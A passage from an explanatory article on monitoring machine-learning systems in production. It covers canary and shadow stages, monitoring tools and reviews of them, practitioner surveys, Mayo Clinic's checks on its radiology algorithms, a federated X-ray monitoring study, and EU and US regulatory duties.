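Like a replay, a shadow stage needs few messages to detect a change in confidence. A canary stage needs more, because each model gets different messages. If the shop sends 5% of its 400 hourly e-mails to the new model, it takes ten hours to collect 200 e-mails, which is enough to detect a fall of 0.06 but not one of 0.01. But only the canary stage shows how customers react to the new answers.

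Engineers retrained models automatically but usually decided by hand whether to promote one to the next stage. Many considered a business measure, such as how many people subscribed, as well as accuracy. The process can take months, and customers' habits or the company's goals sometimes change before it ends.

### What the tools compute

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists 60 tools: 22 open-source ones, 24 sold as online services, four from cloud providers, four that companies built for themselves and six research prototypes. No source in the review monitored all five parts of a system, namely data preparation, the model, any agents built on it, the servers and the business application. An operator therefore usually combines several tools:

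| Task | Examples | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| Check incoming data | TensorFlow Data Validation (open source) | Rules for each column and values that break them |
| Test for shifts | Evidently and Alibi Detect (open source), Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor (cloud) | Differences between recent data and a reference sample |
| Estimate accuracy without labels | NannyML (open source) | Expected performance, using methods such as CBPE |
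| Compare slices | Evidently (open source), Arize AI (online service) | Results for separate groups of requests |
| Trace language models | Arize Phoenix (open source), LangSmith (online service) | A record of each search, reply and tool call |
| Store and chart measurements | Prometheus and Grafana (open source) | Any number the operator sends, such as hourly confidence |

Prometheus and Grafana were among the most frequently mentioned tools in the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues. Both tools were built for ordinary software and don't test for shifts, so the shop would calculate average confidence in its own code and send it to them. The review found that cloud providers' tools cover more tasks than open-source ones, but they work best when the model runs on the same provider's cloud. An online service may also require the shop to send customers' messages to another company, which the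 shop's privacy rules may forbid.

A tool included in a review may no longer be maintained. Before adopting one, operators should check for a recent release and recent replies to bug reports.

There is little independent evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported tests in live use. For example, Sentry says on its website that its product made resolving incidents 20 to 30% faster, but gives no formal evaluation. Operators can test a tool themselves by adding a known fault to stored data, such as a column of zeros, and checking whether and how quickly the tool detects it.

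Few published methods monitor confidence. In the 2025 review, 28 of 136 studies measured accuracy against labels, but only six used the model's uncertainty to monitor its performance. Monitoring for concept shift is even rarer, appearing in only two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review.

### What practitioners report

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. Seventy percent had encountered problems in a deployed system, most often a decline in the model's performance. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked by hand because the tools were too complex or didn't suit their work. Respondents found alert thresholds hard to set, and said monitoring added to their workload and used a lot of storage.

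The researchers recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn messages and a paid survey site, and two thirds of respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, cited in this one, found that most deployed models had no monitoring.

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten were not yet monitoring their AI products, largely because they were still evaluating them. The most common monitoring method was to compare the product's answers with radiologists' reports by hand. One radiologist used software to extract diagnoses from the reports automatically, but others doubted that such software was accurate enough.

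Some products have a button for agreeing or disagreeing with each answer. One radiologist pointed out that people tend to click when the product is wrong and not when it is right. If radiologists click on 80% of errors but only 10% of correct answers, almost half of the clicks will mark errors even when the product is 90% accurate. Clicks are therefore useful for finding errors, but not for estimating accuracy.

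The radiologists complained most about a lack of time, and one did the work unpaid. Nobody had defined an "AI adverse event" or explained how to report one, and one supplier had offered no advice on monitoring. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and knew nine of the participants, which may have influenced their answers.

### Mayo Clinic's radiology algorithms

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had released 17 of its own algorithms into its radiology practice by the time of a 2026 report. According to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, these algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or measure them, and the others process images, for example by removing noise. Before 2024, the team often learned of a fault only when a radiologist asked where a result was. It then introduced checks on three timescales:

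| Frequency | What the team checks |
|---|---|
| Daily | Crashes, high memory use and problems reported by staff |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, scanner settings and patients' characteristics |
| Yearly | Causes of failure, users' opinions and whether the algorithm still meets a clinical need |

The simplest measure, the number of runs, revealed two faults. An algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain dropped to zero runs a week because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. The team processed the scans on request until it updated the routing rules. An algorithm that outlines the prostate also dropped to zero after a change to the hospital's systems. The team retired this algorithm because another model could already do the job.

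These two algorithms normally run about 30 times a week, so a week without runs is clear evidence of a fault. One of the others averages only three runs a week. If scans arrive independently, it will have no runs in about one week out of 20 by chance, so the team can't treat one empty week as proof of a fault.

In another case, radiologists' responses to an algorithm that measures body composition rose sharply. A new user had been responding to its results by mistake while looking for those of a kidney-stone algorithm. A response can add information to a patient's record, so the team improved its training material.

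The hardest fault to diagnose affected an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. It often crashed, but each report looked like a separate problem. During the yearly review, the team compared failed and successful scans and found that many of the failed scans came from a new type of CT scanner. Its large images and thin slices caused the failures, not the scanner itself, since many of its scans worked. The team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and began to develop a new model for them.

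These crashes take up staff time. Specialists took a median of 19 minutes to finish a case with an outline from the algorithm and 44 minutes without one. The algorithm could also run for over an hour on the large images before failing, longer than a specialist took to do the work by hand. Cook and colleagues don't report how many hours staff spend on monitoring, so their account can't show whether the time saved exceeds this.

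### Monitoring shared between hospitals

Many hospitals don't have the staff to build a system like Mayo's. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a shared system at two large British hospital trusts. Each trust processed its X-rays on its own network and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

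Researchers ran 898 stored chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at another through two commercial AI products. Results reached the monitoring dashboard in 20 seconds on average. The system tracked unusual images, the share of X-rays in which each product reported each finding, and how often human readers accepted a product's answers.

At the first trust, the system flagged 78 X-rays as unusual. The researchers report that 90% of these had real quality problems, most often poor patient positioning, so the system can pick out images to inspect. But the number it flagged is not evidence of a shift, because the researchers had set the threshold to flag nearly a tenth of the images whether or not anything had changed.

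For the second signal, the researchers used a version of CUSUM that adjusts for patients' age and sex. It raised three alarms for one product and one for the other. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each finding had two charts, one for increases and one for decreases. A product with 20 findings would therefore have about two false alarms on average, so some or all of the four alarms may be false.

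Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions. At the first trust, their agreement with the products stayed about the same. At the second, it rose from about 70% to 83% over the ten sessions, according to the fitted model. The readers may have learned when to trust the products, or they may have stopped checking carefully. It's impossible to tell which from this study, because it had no correct diagnoses to compare with the readers' answers.

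The second trust's results for the other two signals are missing because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it. A hospital would have the same problem if it investigated a slow decline or one it discovered only at a yearly review. Luis and colleagues recommend longer storage and automatic archiving. Their study was a simulation on old X-rays and didn't test whether anyone would respond to the alarms or whether patients would benefit.

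### What the law requires

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how their devices perform after sale. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems that assess job applicants or borrowers. The provider must have a plan for monitoring the system throughout its life. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so a 30-day limit like the one in the British study would be too short.

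The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk uses and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively. Operators should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. Since February 2, 2026, manufacturers' quality systems have also had to follow rules based on the international standard ISO 13485, which covers feedback and complaints after sale. The FDA can order further monitoring of particular devices, but it has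 no general rule requiring AI devices to track confidence or distribution shift.

The FDA also regulates how manufacturers update a model. Chow and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer that responds to an alarm by retraining in a way the plan doesn't cover may need a new authorisation first.
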